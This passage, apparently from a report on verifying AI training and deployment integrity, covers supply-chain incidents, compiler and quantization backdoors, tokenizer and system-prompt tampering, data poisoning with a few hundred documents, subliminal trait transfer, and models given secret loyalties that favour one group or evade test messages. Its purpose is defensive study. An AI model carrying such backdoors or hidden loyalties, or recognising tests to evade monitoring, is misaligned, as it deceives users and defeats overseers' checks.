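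In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well the finished model predicts text that the auditor has chosen, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. For the operations the paper covered, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. The proof can expose a false claim about a model's performance but, like any test of behaviour, it can't rule out a backdoor.

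Another way to save work is to prove only some of the steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) mentions two earlier systems that do this with random samples. Peigné and colleagues propose a version for the largest models, in which the trainer publishes hashes during the run and devices on the network independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks steps, and the trainer proves them using the same rounded arithmetic as the GPUs. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about three years.

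Nobody has built the system, and its designers list 13 unsolved problems. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models. Even if it works, it checks only a sample, so it would probably miss a single altered step. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more cautious approach, in which auditors rerun random samples on isolated computers and switch to zero-knowledge proofs only if these mature.

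### Cost, assumptions and smallest detectable change

In this table, a method reliably catches a change if it does so at least 95 percent of the time in a run of 85,000 steps. For SciCheck, the last column gives the share of the run that the trainer faked.

| Method | Cost | Main assumptions | Smallest change reliably caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay with chained hashes | 1% of the run, if the weights before each chosen step are available | Trainer can't predict the choice of steps; auditor's machine gives identical bits | About 300 altered steps |
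| Verde | At least one more full run | One honest trainer; all machines give identical bits | One operation in one step |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time for 2 billion weights | Recording program is secure; initial weights are known; one attempt per run | About 300 altered steps |
| Proof-of-learning | Stored checkpoints and a partial replay | Nobody forges the log | None against a skilled forger |
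| Proof-of-training-data | Stored checkpoints and memory tests | Trainer adds no undeclared data | None for added data |
| SciCheck | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Auditor is honest; trainer can't predict the choice of stretches; tolerance is tight | About 26% with 10 stretches, 10% with 29 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 1,000 times the step for low-rank fine-tuning, far more for pretraining | The mathematics and proof software are sound; training uses the converted arithmetic | One altered step |

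## From finished weights to the model that users reach

The methods for checking a training run all end with a hash of the finished weights, but chatbot users don't interact with that file directly. The developer usually transforms the weights several times before release. Other software then controls what text the model receives, how each word of its output is selected, and which model answers. Anyone who can alter this software can change the answers without changing the approved weights.

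### The steps after training

Developers often start by merging several checkpoints, usually by averaging them. If a weight is 0.41, 0.42 and 0.46 in three checkpoints, the merged model uses 0.43. They may then convert the weights to another file format and quantize them. A compiler turns the network's operations into routines for a particular chip, and an inference engine loads the weights and runs the routines.

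When a user sends a message, a router chooses a model and a server. The server puts the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the message. A chat template adds markers that show who wrote each part, and the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Safety filters, often smaller models, check the message, the answer or both.

| Step | What goes in and what comes out | Can someone repeat it exactly? | What a change could do |
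|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Several checkpoints become one | Yes, with a fixed order and number format | Mix in a poisoned checkpoint |
| Format conversion | The same numbers in a different kind of file | Yes | Swap weights, or add code that runs on loading |
| Quantization | Weights become a smaller file | Yes for simple rounding, harder for methods that adjust to sample text | Weaken protections or bring out hidden behaviour |
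| Tokenizer and chat template | Text becomes a list of numbers | Yes | Insert hidden text or change how the model reads a word |
| System prompt | Instructions join the user's message | Yes, if the developer keeps every version | Change the answers on any subject |
| Compilation | Operations become routines for one chip | Often not, if the compiler times routines and picks the fastest | Add a backdoor that no earlier file contains |
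| Inference engine | Weights and numbered text become an answer | The software yes, the answers only with special routines | Change which words the model picks |
| Routing | A request goes to a model and server | The rules yes, single decisions depend on traffic | Send some users to a different model |
| Safety filters | A message or answer passes or gets blocked | As for the main model | Let dangerous answers through |

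A small change to the tokenizer or chat template can greatly change how the model behaves. If someone swaps the numbers for "allow" and "deny" in the tokenizer's file, the model reads every "deny" as "allow". A chat template can be a small program, so it could add a hidden instruction only when a message mentions a certain company.

### Rebuilding what happens after training

Debian's method suits most of these steps. To check a quantized version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a rebuilder needs the approved weights, the exact version of the quantization tool and its settings. If the tool uses simple rounding, an ordinary computer can process the 14 gigabytes of weights in a single pass, and the rebuilder then compares hashes. By contrast, replaying the whole training of Open-1B, a model less than a quarter the size, would take a data-centre GPU more than two years.

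The inference engine, the compiler and the conversion programs also need checking, but they are ordinary software with source code, so reproducible builds apply to them directly. CoSAI suggests that a hub that converts a model to a new format before redistributing it can make its own signed claim about the new file.

The system prompt, chat template, routing rules and filter settings can be checked without a rebuild. They are mostly short text files that a developer can keep in version control, have a second person review, and hash. System prompts often include the current date, which would change the hash every day, much as build dates changed the hashes of Debian's packages. The developer can hash the text with a placeholder instead of the date.

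A few steps are harder:

- The compiler's choice of routines can vary, but the developer can save it and give it to the rebuilder.
- Some quantization methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round. The rebuilder then needs the same text and arithmetic that gives identical bits.
- A safety filter that is itself a neural network has its own training run, which is as difficult to verify as any other, though usually smaller.
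- Routing decisions depend on how busy each server was at that moment. A developer can log them but can't recreate the traffic.

The file format itself can be dangerous. Developers have long shared models in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions Sleepy Pickle, an attack the security firm created that uses this ability to swap a model's weights during loading. A matching hash shows only that the pickle file arrived unchanged, including any harmful code. CoSAI's example of a sensible policy is to refuse all pickle files, signed or not.

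### Backdoors that appear during compilation or quantization

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that an attacker can add a backdoor during compilation, one of these later steps. Inspecting the training data or the weights could not reveal the backdoor, because it is added after training. Independent rebuilding is a good defence, since a rebuilder with a clean compiler would get a different program from the one released.

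In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues prepared models with a hidden trigger that had no effect until an official, unmodified compiler processed them. This is possible because compilation slightly changes how a model's numbers are rounded. Across six models and three compilers, the trigger worked every time after compilation, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same. They also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face and found inputs that acted as triggers after compilation in 31 of them, although nobody had planted these.

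Quantization can hide harmful behavior in a similar way. With a step of 0.01, weights of 0.4173 and 0.4228 are both stored as 42, so many different originals produce the same quantized file. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can behave well in its original form and harmfully once a user quantizes it with a standard tool. A 2025 follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, tested the attack on a file format that many people use to run models at home. The quantized model wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the original.

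Rebuilding doesn't help against attacks that use an honest compiler or quantization tool. The attacker has prepared the approved weights to become harmful when quantized or compiled, so every rebuilder gets the same harmful result and all the hashes match. The developer has to test the final version, after quantization and compilation, instead of relying on tests of the original.

### The PyTorch nightly dependency

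In December 2022, an attacker got a malicious program onto the computers of people who installed PyTorch's nightly version, a test version released daily. The nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own site. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Python's installer gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's site, so it fetched the attacker's package.

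According to PyTorch, anyone who installed the nightly version for Linux with that installer between 25 and 30 December was exposed. The malicious program ran when other code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected the user's login keys for other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home folder, then sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

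This program stole files and did not tamper with models. But it ran with the same permissions as the user's own programs. On a server that runs a model, code with those permissions could change the weights in memory or edit the model's answers, and a hash of the weights on disk would still match.

Rebuilding PyTorch would not have exposed the attack, because PyTorch's own files were genuine. The installer looked for the dependency by name, and would have rejected the attacker's package if it had also required a particular hash. Debian's rebuilders and Kettle both work from fixed lists of dependencies, and a developer can do the same for a model server with little effort. PyTorch made a narrower fix, renaming the dependency pytorch-triton and registering a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name.

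### xAI's change to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. xAI said the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

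xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. Evidently the live service could accept a prompt that had not passed review, just as SolarWinds' signing system accepted whatever the build server produced. It was also not the first such change. xAI had blamed an earlier incident in February on an unauthorized modification too, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

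As remedies, the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The review requirement matters most for integrity because it would have stopped the change before any user saw it. Publishing the prompts allows outside scrutiny only if they are the ones Grok receives.

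Less than two months later, in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to an update to code upstream of the bot, which was live for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). xAI then experimented to find the instructions responsible. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the lines it identified, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

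Willison observes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that that line did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history. He recommends that xAI update the public list automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would prevent an honest company from forgetting, but an intruder could still add instructions at a later stage without changing the published prompt, much as SUNSPOT left SolarWinds' repository clean. To detect this, the developer would have to hash the complete text as it enters the model and compare the hash with that of the approved version.

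Asking the chatbot for its prompt isn't a reliable check either. When a user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have found the regular Grok 4's prompt by searching the web.

Most developers disclosed even less to users. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Meta and DeepSeek published their weights, but not the system prompts for the services they ran themselves.

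### Three faults in serving Claude

Even without an attack, faults in this layer can make a model's answers noticeably worse. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that the answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in Anthropic's infrastructure, not in the models.

The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version able to read much longer texts. At first, 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted in this period. Some users were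 affected much more than others, because the router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

On 25 August Anthropic also deployed a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to questions in English could have Thai characters in the middle, and some computer code had obvious errors.

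The third fault was in a compiler. To choose the next token, the servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong candidates and dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had unknowingly been hiding this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. In August 2025 engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

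A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases. Anthropic's tests didn't catch the faults either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The first repairs came about a month after the first misrouted request, although users had been complaining for most of that time. An attacker who altered one answer in a million would attract far fewer complaints.

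Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, developed more sensitive tests, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. Continuous tests work well against accidents like the routing fault, but less well against an intruder, who might recognise test messages and answer them correctly.

The faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggests a more direct check. A developer could replay a sample of real requests on a separate, trusted system and compare the answers. A difference could reveal a fault or an attack, but at most services normal variation would hide it, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question.

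### Making a model's answers repeatable

A chatbot's answers vary even when developers turn off random sampling by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company published in September 2025, identifies the main cause as variation in how many requests a server processes together. A busy server may process 200 requests at once and a quiet one only three, and the GPU divides its sums differently in each case, which changes the rounding. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. Many people had attributed the problem to the unpredictable timing of a GPU's parallel operations, but the routines that a language model uses to answer a question generally don't depend on timing, and a server that gets exactly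 the same batch of requests twice will give the same answers twice.

To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

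The solution is to make every routine add its numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Three kinds of operation needed new routines, and attention was the hardest. When a server has few requests, the GPU speeds up attention by dividing the earlier text among several workers. It might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 at one time and two parts of 500 at another. Thinking Machines kept the size of the parts constant instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

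The company measured the cost with a smaller model on one GPU:

| Version of the vLLM inference engine | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds |
| Repeatable, first version | 55 seconds |
| Repeatable, with a better attention routine | 42 seconds |

The better version still took 62 percent longer than the standard one, though Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimize it, so it could probably be made faster. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applied the idea to SGLang, another inference engine, where reusing stored work from earlier requests also caused variation.

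If a model's answers are repeatable, a developer can check a live service by rerunning requests on the approved weights and comparing the tokens, as an auditor can do with logged answers from reinforcement learning. If Anthropic had been able to do this, replaying requests on correctly configured servers could have exposed misrouted ones whose original answers differed from the replayed answers, without anyone judging the answers' quality.

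The person replaying the request needs the complete prompt, the settings and the exact version of the engine. They also need the same type of chip, because Thinking Machines warns that results can still differ between hardware and software versions. RepOps, the library behind Open-1B, removes differences in results between chips, but with a much greater loss of speed.

Replaying logged requests does little for an ordinary user by itself, because a backdoored model can be just as consistent. Without the weights, the user can't tell which model answered and has to trust whoever kept the log and whoever does the replay. A rarely triggered backdoor also goes unnoticed unless the replay includes a request that triggered it.

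### Attested serving and Private Cloud Compute

People who download a model can hash it, but users of Claude or Grok receive only text. Remote attestation by the server's processor gives those users something to check. Apple used it in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

The main purpose is privacy, and Apple designed the servers so that not even its own staff can read a user's request. But to keep that promise, the user's device has to know which software will handle the request, and this also protects the software's integrity. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

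1. Apple signs each production version of the server software and enters its measurement in a public transparency log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days.
2. A server starts up and accepts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. Nobody can load more code while it runs, and the server has no remote login for administrators. The model's files have the same protection against alteration as the code.
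3. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestations and compares the measurements with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. The machines that distribute the traffic never get the key.

An administrator who slipped an extra instruction into the code, as happened at xAI in July, would have to release a new signed version and leave an entry in the public log. Devices would refuse a server that ran anything else. Apple also makes it hard to direct a particular user to a compromised server. An outside company hides the user's internet address, and the device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker targeting one user would have to compromise much of the system, which someone would be more likely to notice.

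Users still have to trust Apple's processors and its signing process. If intruders altered the software while Apple was compiling it, Apple would sign the result, the log would list it, and every device would accept it. The attack would be harder to conceal than SUNBURST, because the log is permanent and researchers can examine the published files. But they might not get the files until almost three months after the software went into use.

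Finding a backdoor in those files would also be slow, because Apple publishes them in compiled form and releases the source code for only some security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the parts the company released in October 2024, including the programs that create and check attestations. Researchers can therefore read how a device decides to trust a server, but they can't rebuild all of the server's software from source and compare hashes. Wilde and colleagues found the same gap in most of the protected-machine software they examined.

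Trail of Bits relays a question from the cryptographer Matthew Green about how much of the machine-learning code Apple would open to inspection. This matters for integrity because an attack on that code can change a model's answers without exposing private data. Apple's list of what it publishes includes the operating system, applications and other executable files, but not the weights. Users can be confident that the server runs approved software with protected model files, but outsiders who can't examine the weights have to rely on what Apple says about how the model behaves and where it came from.

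In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that for parts that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent companies must attest to the software, so a flaw in one company's attestation is not enough to make a device trust the wrong software. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system to guard against supply-chain attacks.

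This is better than relying on one manufacturer, but Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept. It also said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer preview, so early users had to rely on an incomplete version.

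## When the approved inputs are themselves malicious

Rebuilding, replaying and attestation all compare a product with something a developer has approved. If the approved material is harmful, a faithful build reproduces the harm and the hashes still match. The SolarWinds attackers had to keep their code out of the source repository because someone might have read it there. An attacker whose code gets into the approved source doesn't need to tamper with the build server.

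### How a trusted maintainer planted the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression program that Linux distributions use to unpack source code. In 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. That October someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements, one of which fixed an apparent reproducibility problem. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that in 2022 people using other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. Collin, who mentioned long-term mental health problems, gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time.

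On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added some compressed files to the repository, supposedly as test files. They contained most of the backdoor in scrambled form. The project already had many such files, and according to its README, people had made many of them by hand, so there was no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened the new files would have seen meaningless bytes, as in the genuine ones.

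The instructions for unpacking the backdoor were not in the repository. Jia Tan put them in the release archive, a bundle of source files that distributions download and compile, and signed it as maintainer. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes how the attack worked:

1. An altered file in the archive, build-to-host.m4, started a hidden script while the build was being set up.
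2. The script checked whether the build was for Linux on an ordinary PC processor, used GCC and the usual linker, and was producing a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format Fedora uses). If not, it did nothing.
3. Otherwise it extracted a piece of compiled code from the test files and added it to liblzma, the program's library.
4. On Debian and several other systems, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads liblzma indirectly. The backdoor then replaced a function that the server uses to check login keys.

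An attacker with the right key could then run any command on the machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his test systems took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the delay to liblzma. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. Few people were using the affected versions, which distributions had included mostly in pre-release systems.

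### What rebuilding XZ would have shown

The backdoored package would have passed the check that Debian's rebuilders now run. Its source package contained the malicious archive, and the script would have detected a Debian build, so the rebuilt copy would have had the same backdoor and the same hash.

Building from the repository is a better test. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes compiling the program twice, once from the release archive and once from the snapshot that GitHub generates from the repository. When he tried this on NixOS with a malicious release, the two compiled libraries were identical, because the malicious script found neither a Debian nor an RPM build and did nothing. When he set a variable that marks an RPM build, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The larger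 one also contained a function name that analysts had already linked to the backdoor.

| Second build of XZ | Compared with Debian's package |
|---|---|
| From the release archive, as a Debian package | Match, both with the backdoor |
| From the release archive, but not as a Debian or RPM package | Mismatch, although the rebuilder has ignored the build instructions |
| From the repository, as a Debian package | Mismatch, with the added code visible |
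| From the repository, if the attacker had put the script there too | Match, both with the backdoor |

Malka acknowledges that his method finds only changes that affect the finished file, and calls his title "a little bit catchy". His test would have given NixOS no warning, but the same comparison on Debian probably would have exposed the attack. The table's last row shows a more serious limit, because Jia Tan had the authority to put the script in the repository. The attacker presumably kept it out because more people might have read it there, but the test files went unnoticed in the repository for almost five weeks.

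Comparing the archive directly with the repository can turn up harmless differences, because maintainers often have good reasons to add files to a release, such as manual pages and ready-made configuration scripts. Reproducible Builds (2024) mentions that distributions agree on the source of zsh 5.9, a command-line program, although it doesn't match zsh's repository. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* points out that XZ's archives normally contain many generated configuration files, so one more would not have stood out.

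The solution is to make the archive itself reproducible. The database project PostgreSQL lets anyone regenerate its release archive from the repository and compare the results. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recommends that other projects do the same, and suggests that distributions could build directly from repositories instead. Since December 2025, Debian's orig-check service has tried to regenerate the archives that Debian uses, according to the Reproducible Builds project. Josefsson argues in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) that people's time is better spent auditing the code in version control than the differences between it and the archives.

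Some source code never appears in a repository because programs generate it during the build. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) covers 85 releases of popular Java packages that Google or Oracle had rebuilt from source different from the original. Generated code was the main cause of the differences. In a few cases, the two builds had started from different versions in the repository. For Apache Commons Text 1.11.0, the label marking the release pointed to a change missing from the published package.

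### Thompson's compiler

XZ's repository contained at least part of the attack. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that leaves no trace in any source code. It works like this:

1. The attacker adds two rules to a compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the login program, it adds a secret password. When it recognises its own source, it adds both rules to the new compiler.
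2. The attacker compiles this source with an honest compiler, which produces a malicious one.
3. The attacker deletes the two rules from the source and distributes the malicious compiler.
4. Someone later compiles the clean source with that compiler. The result contains both rules again, and so does every compiler built with it.

If the specified compiler is compromised, everyone who rebuilds with it gets a program with the same secret password and the same hash. Thompson built a prototype of this attack. But if the developers rewrite the compiler's source enough, the compromised compiler may no longer recognise it, and the backdoor disappears.

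Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, avoided this weakness by using a simpler tool, GNU strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs and never handles source code. NixOS builds its tools from a starting set of about twenty ready-made programs, including strip, and the old strip processes each newly compiled strip. The researchers added a small piece of code to the first copy of strip. The code copied itself into the next strip, and from there into nearly everything else.

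Of the 3,791 programs in the NixOS graphical installer that the researchers could run from the command line, 3,790 carried the code. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns strip off. Every package still compiled and every functional test passed, partly because the code stayed inactive during builds. On a user's machine it only printed a message, but it could have been written to steal passwords. NixOS uses the same package collection that did so well in the reproducibility tests, and a rebuilder who started from the same twenty programs would have produced the same infected files and confirmed them as a match.

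### Diverse double-compiling

In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. It checks a suspect compiler, A, using an independently written compiler, T. The test requires A's source code and builds that always give the same result.

1. The tester compiles A's source with A. The result should be identical to A.
2. The tester compiles A's source with T. The new compiler, A1, has different bytes from A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if T is honest, A1 does exactly what A's source describes.
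3. The tester compiles A's source once more, this time with A1, and gets A2.
4. The tester compares A2 with A. If A is honest, then A and A1 follow the same source code and must translate the same input identically, so A2 and A match bit for bit.

If A contains Thompson's rules, A2 will not, so their hashes will differ. T can be slow and have faults, as long as it translates A's source correctly and doesn't carry the same backdoor. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a deliberately corrupted compiler and also applied it to GCC.

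The method shows that a compiler matches its source, but not that the source is harmless. It can also miss an attack on another tool. Malka and colleagues explain that if both sides of the comparison use the same infected copy of the tool strip, the added code appears in both results and the hashes match. The tester would also need independent versions of strip and any other tool that can alter finished programs. The researchers found that patchelf, which adjusts where programs look for their libraries, could carry the attack in the same way.

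### Bootstrapping from 357 bytes

Another defence is to stop relying on ready-made compilers. Developers of the Guix distribution start from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check byte by byte. It can build a slightly more capable program from readable source, and that program builds a simple assembler (a program that turns readable instructions into machine code). Each tool builds a better one, up to a modern C compiler.

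The chain is long. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops part of it, notes in an email quoted by Reproducible Builds (2025) that it still needs very old software such as GCC 2.95.3. Pnut, a C compiler that Laurent Huberdeau presented in a master's thesis, may offer a shorter route. According to Reproducible Builds, pnut can build itself from readable source using any standard Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The developer can choose among many independently written shells, so an attacker would have to compromise the right one in advance.

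Bootstrapping removes hidden code that exists only in the tools, but it would have preserved the XZ backdoor because that arrived as source files. It also runs on a processor and an operating system that somebody else made.

### Reviewing training data

Nobody could review a language model's training data as thoroughly as source code. Open-1B was trained on 450 billion tokens, or roughly 340 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 11,000 years to finish, and the largest models train on many times more text.

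An attacker needs to hide very little in the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment so far on poisoning pretraining data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and a long run of random tokens, to train the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

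A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were just as vulnerable as the smallest, even though they saw more than 20 times as much clean text. Many people had expected that an attacker would have to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

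Spot checks are impractical at this concentration. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the largest dataset contained about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. A reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one, which would take almost 80 years. If the dataset had ten times as much clean text and the same number of poisoned documents, the review would take ten times as long.

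Automatic filters are much faster than people and could easily find pages that end in gibberish, but a real attacker would write more natural text. The experiment also tested only a crude backdoor in models far smaller than today's largest, and the researchers said they did not know whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. The result is therefore stronger evidence that poisoned data is hard to find than that a sophisticated backdoor is easy to plant.

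### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that data can change a model's behaviour even when it looks harmless to every reader. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except plain numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the filtered lists and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose owls 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent afterwards.

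More dangerous traits could spread the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists of numbers it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. The effect mostly disappeared when the student was a different kind of model from the teacher.

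Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that helps explain this. Suppose that the teacher and the student begin with identical weights, and that a little extra training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any given text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J* × *d*. When the student learns to imitate them, its first small step is proportional to *Jᵀ* × *J* × *d*, where *Jᵀ* is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. To compare the direction of this step with the teacher's change, multiply the two weight by weight and add up the results:

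`d · (Jᵀ J d) = |J d|² ≥ 0`

A square can't be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer *J* × *d* and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only a single small step, so the evidence for ordinary fine-tuning comes from the experiments.

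Subliminal learning is the nearest known counterpart to Thompson's compiler, because one generation of a tool passes a hidden property to the next through material that an honest reviewer would approve. Thompson's compiler recognises its target and copies its rules exactly in every generation, but subliminal learning can happen without anyone planning it and often weakens the trait. The harmful teacher's student, for example, still gave mostly harmless answers. For the defence, it matters more that the lists of numbers themselves carry the trait. Even an untampered training program on a trusted machine will pass it on, whereas an untampered compiler turns Thompson's clean source code into a clean program.

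### Could a second teacher play Wheeler's part?

Wheeler's method does not work for training data written by a model. Its final comparison works because the source code determines exactly what an honest compiler must produce, but a request for training examples has no single correct result. If a developer asked two unrelated teacher models for random numbers, the models would write different numbers even if both were honest. The students trained on those numbers would end up with different weights, so their hashes would differ every time.

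The developer could compare the students' behaviour instead. If only the first teacher's student shows a preference for owls, something in its data is probably responsible. This comparison works for traits that someone thinks to ask about, but like any other test, it would miss a backdoor that appears only with a secret trigger.

A second teacher is more useful as a replacement for the first. In the 2025 experiments, hidden traits seldom passed between unrelated models, so a developer can reduce the risk by not training a model on data generated by closely related models. That is not a complete defence either, because *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack, adapted from subliminal learning, that works across different models even after another model has paraphrased every example.

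Reviewing how the data was made is more promising than inspecting the data itself. The instruction to love owls is one readable sentence, while the lists of numbers it produced look harmless. If the developer records the teacher's exact weights, instructions and random seeds, a reviewer can read the instructions and regenerate the lists, as an auditor can do with logged answers from reinforcement learning. This treats synthetic data like a compiled program, which developers judge by its source code. The reviewer also has to check how the teacher was trained, since the harmful teacher got its traits from fine-tuning rather than instructions. Text from the web usually has no record of how it was made.

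Bootstrapping is in one way easier for models than for compilers, because starting a new model does not require an old one. The random starting weights come from a seed, so anyone can regenerate them. In practice, though, developers use earlier models to filter text, write examples and score answers. A fully bootstrapped model would need a documented chain of those models, going back to ones trained on text that no model had written or selected. It would still contain any poison that people had put in that text.

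### Insiders and two-person approval

By the time of the attack, Jia Tan was an insider with the authority to change the source and publish releases. An employee who can change training data, or the rewards in reinforcement learning, has similar power over a model. Software projects usually guard against this by requiring a second person to approve each change, but this helps only to the extent that the second person can understand the change.

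| Change to the training | What a second person can read | Value of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, or a program that scores answers | Every line | About as high as in ordinary software |
| Written instructions for a model that scores answers | Every line | High for the instructions, low for how the model applies them |
| Examples written by another model | The instructions and a sample of the results | High only with a full record of how that model was made |
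| Web text | The list of sources, the filters and a sample | Low against a few hundred documents |
| Human ratings | A sample of answers and ratings | Depends on who gave the ratings |

Approval also requires two independent people. If XZ had required a second signature, the attacker could have tried to supply one under another name. Someone called Hans Jansen, who has no other presence on the internet, contributed code that the backdoor later relied on and then campaigned for Debian to adopt the malicious version. A company at least knows who its employees are. But Collin would probably have approved the test files anyway, because he had no way to see what they contained.

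In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a particularly serious insider attack, in which someone gives a model a secret loyalty. Such a model would work normally for everyone, but when it mattered it would favour one person or group, for example by hiding evidence of their misconduct or helping them to seize power. The person responsible might be the head of the company, in which case two-person approval offers little protection because the second approver works for the first. It would help more if some approvers answered to an outside body.

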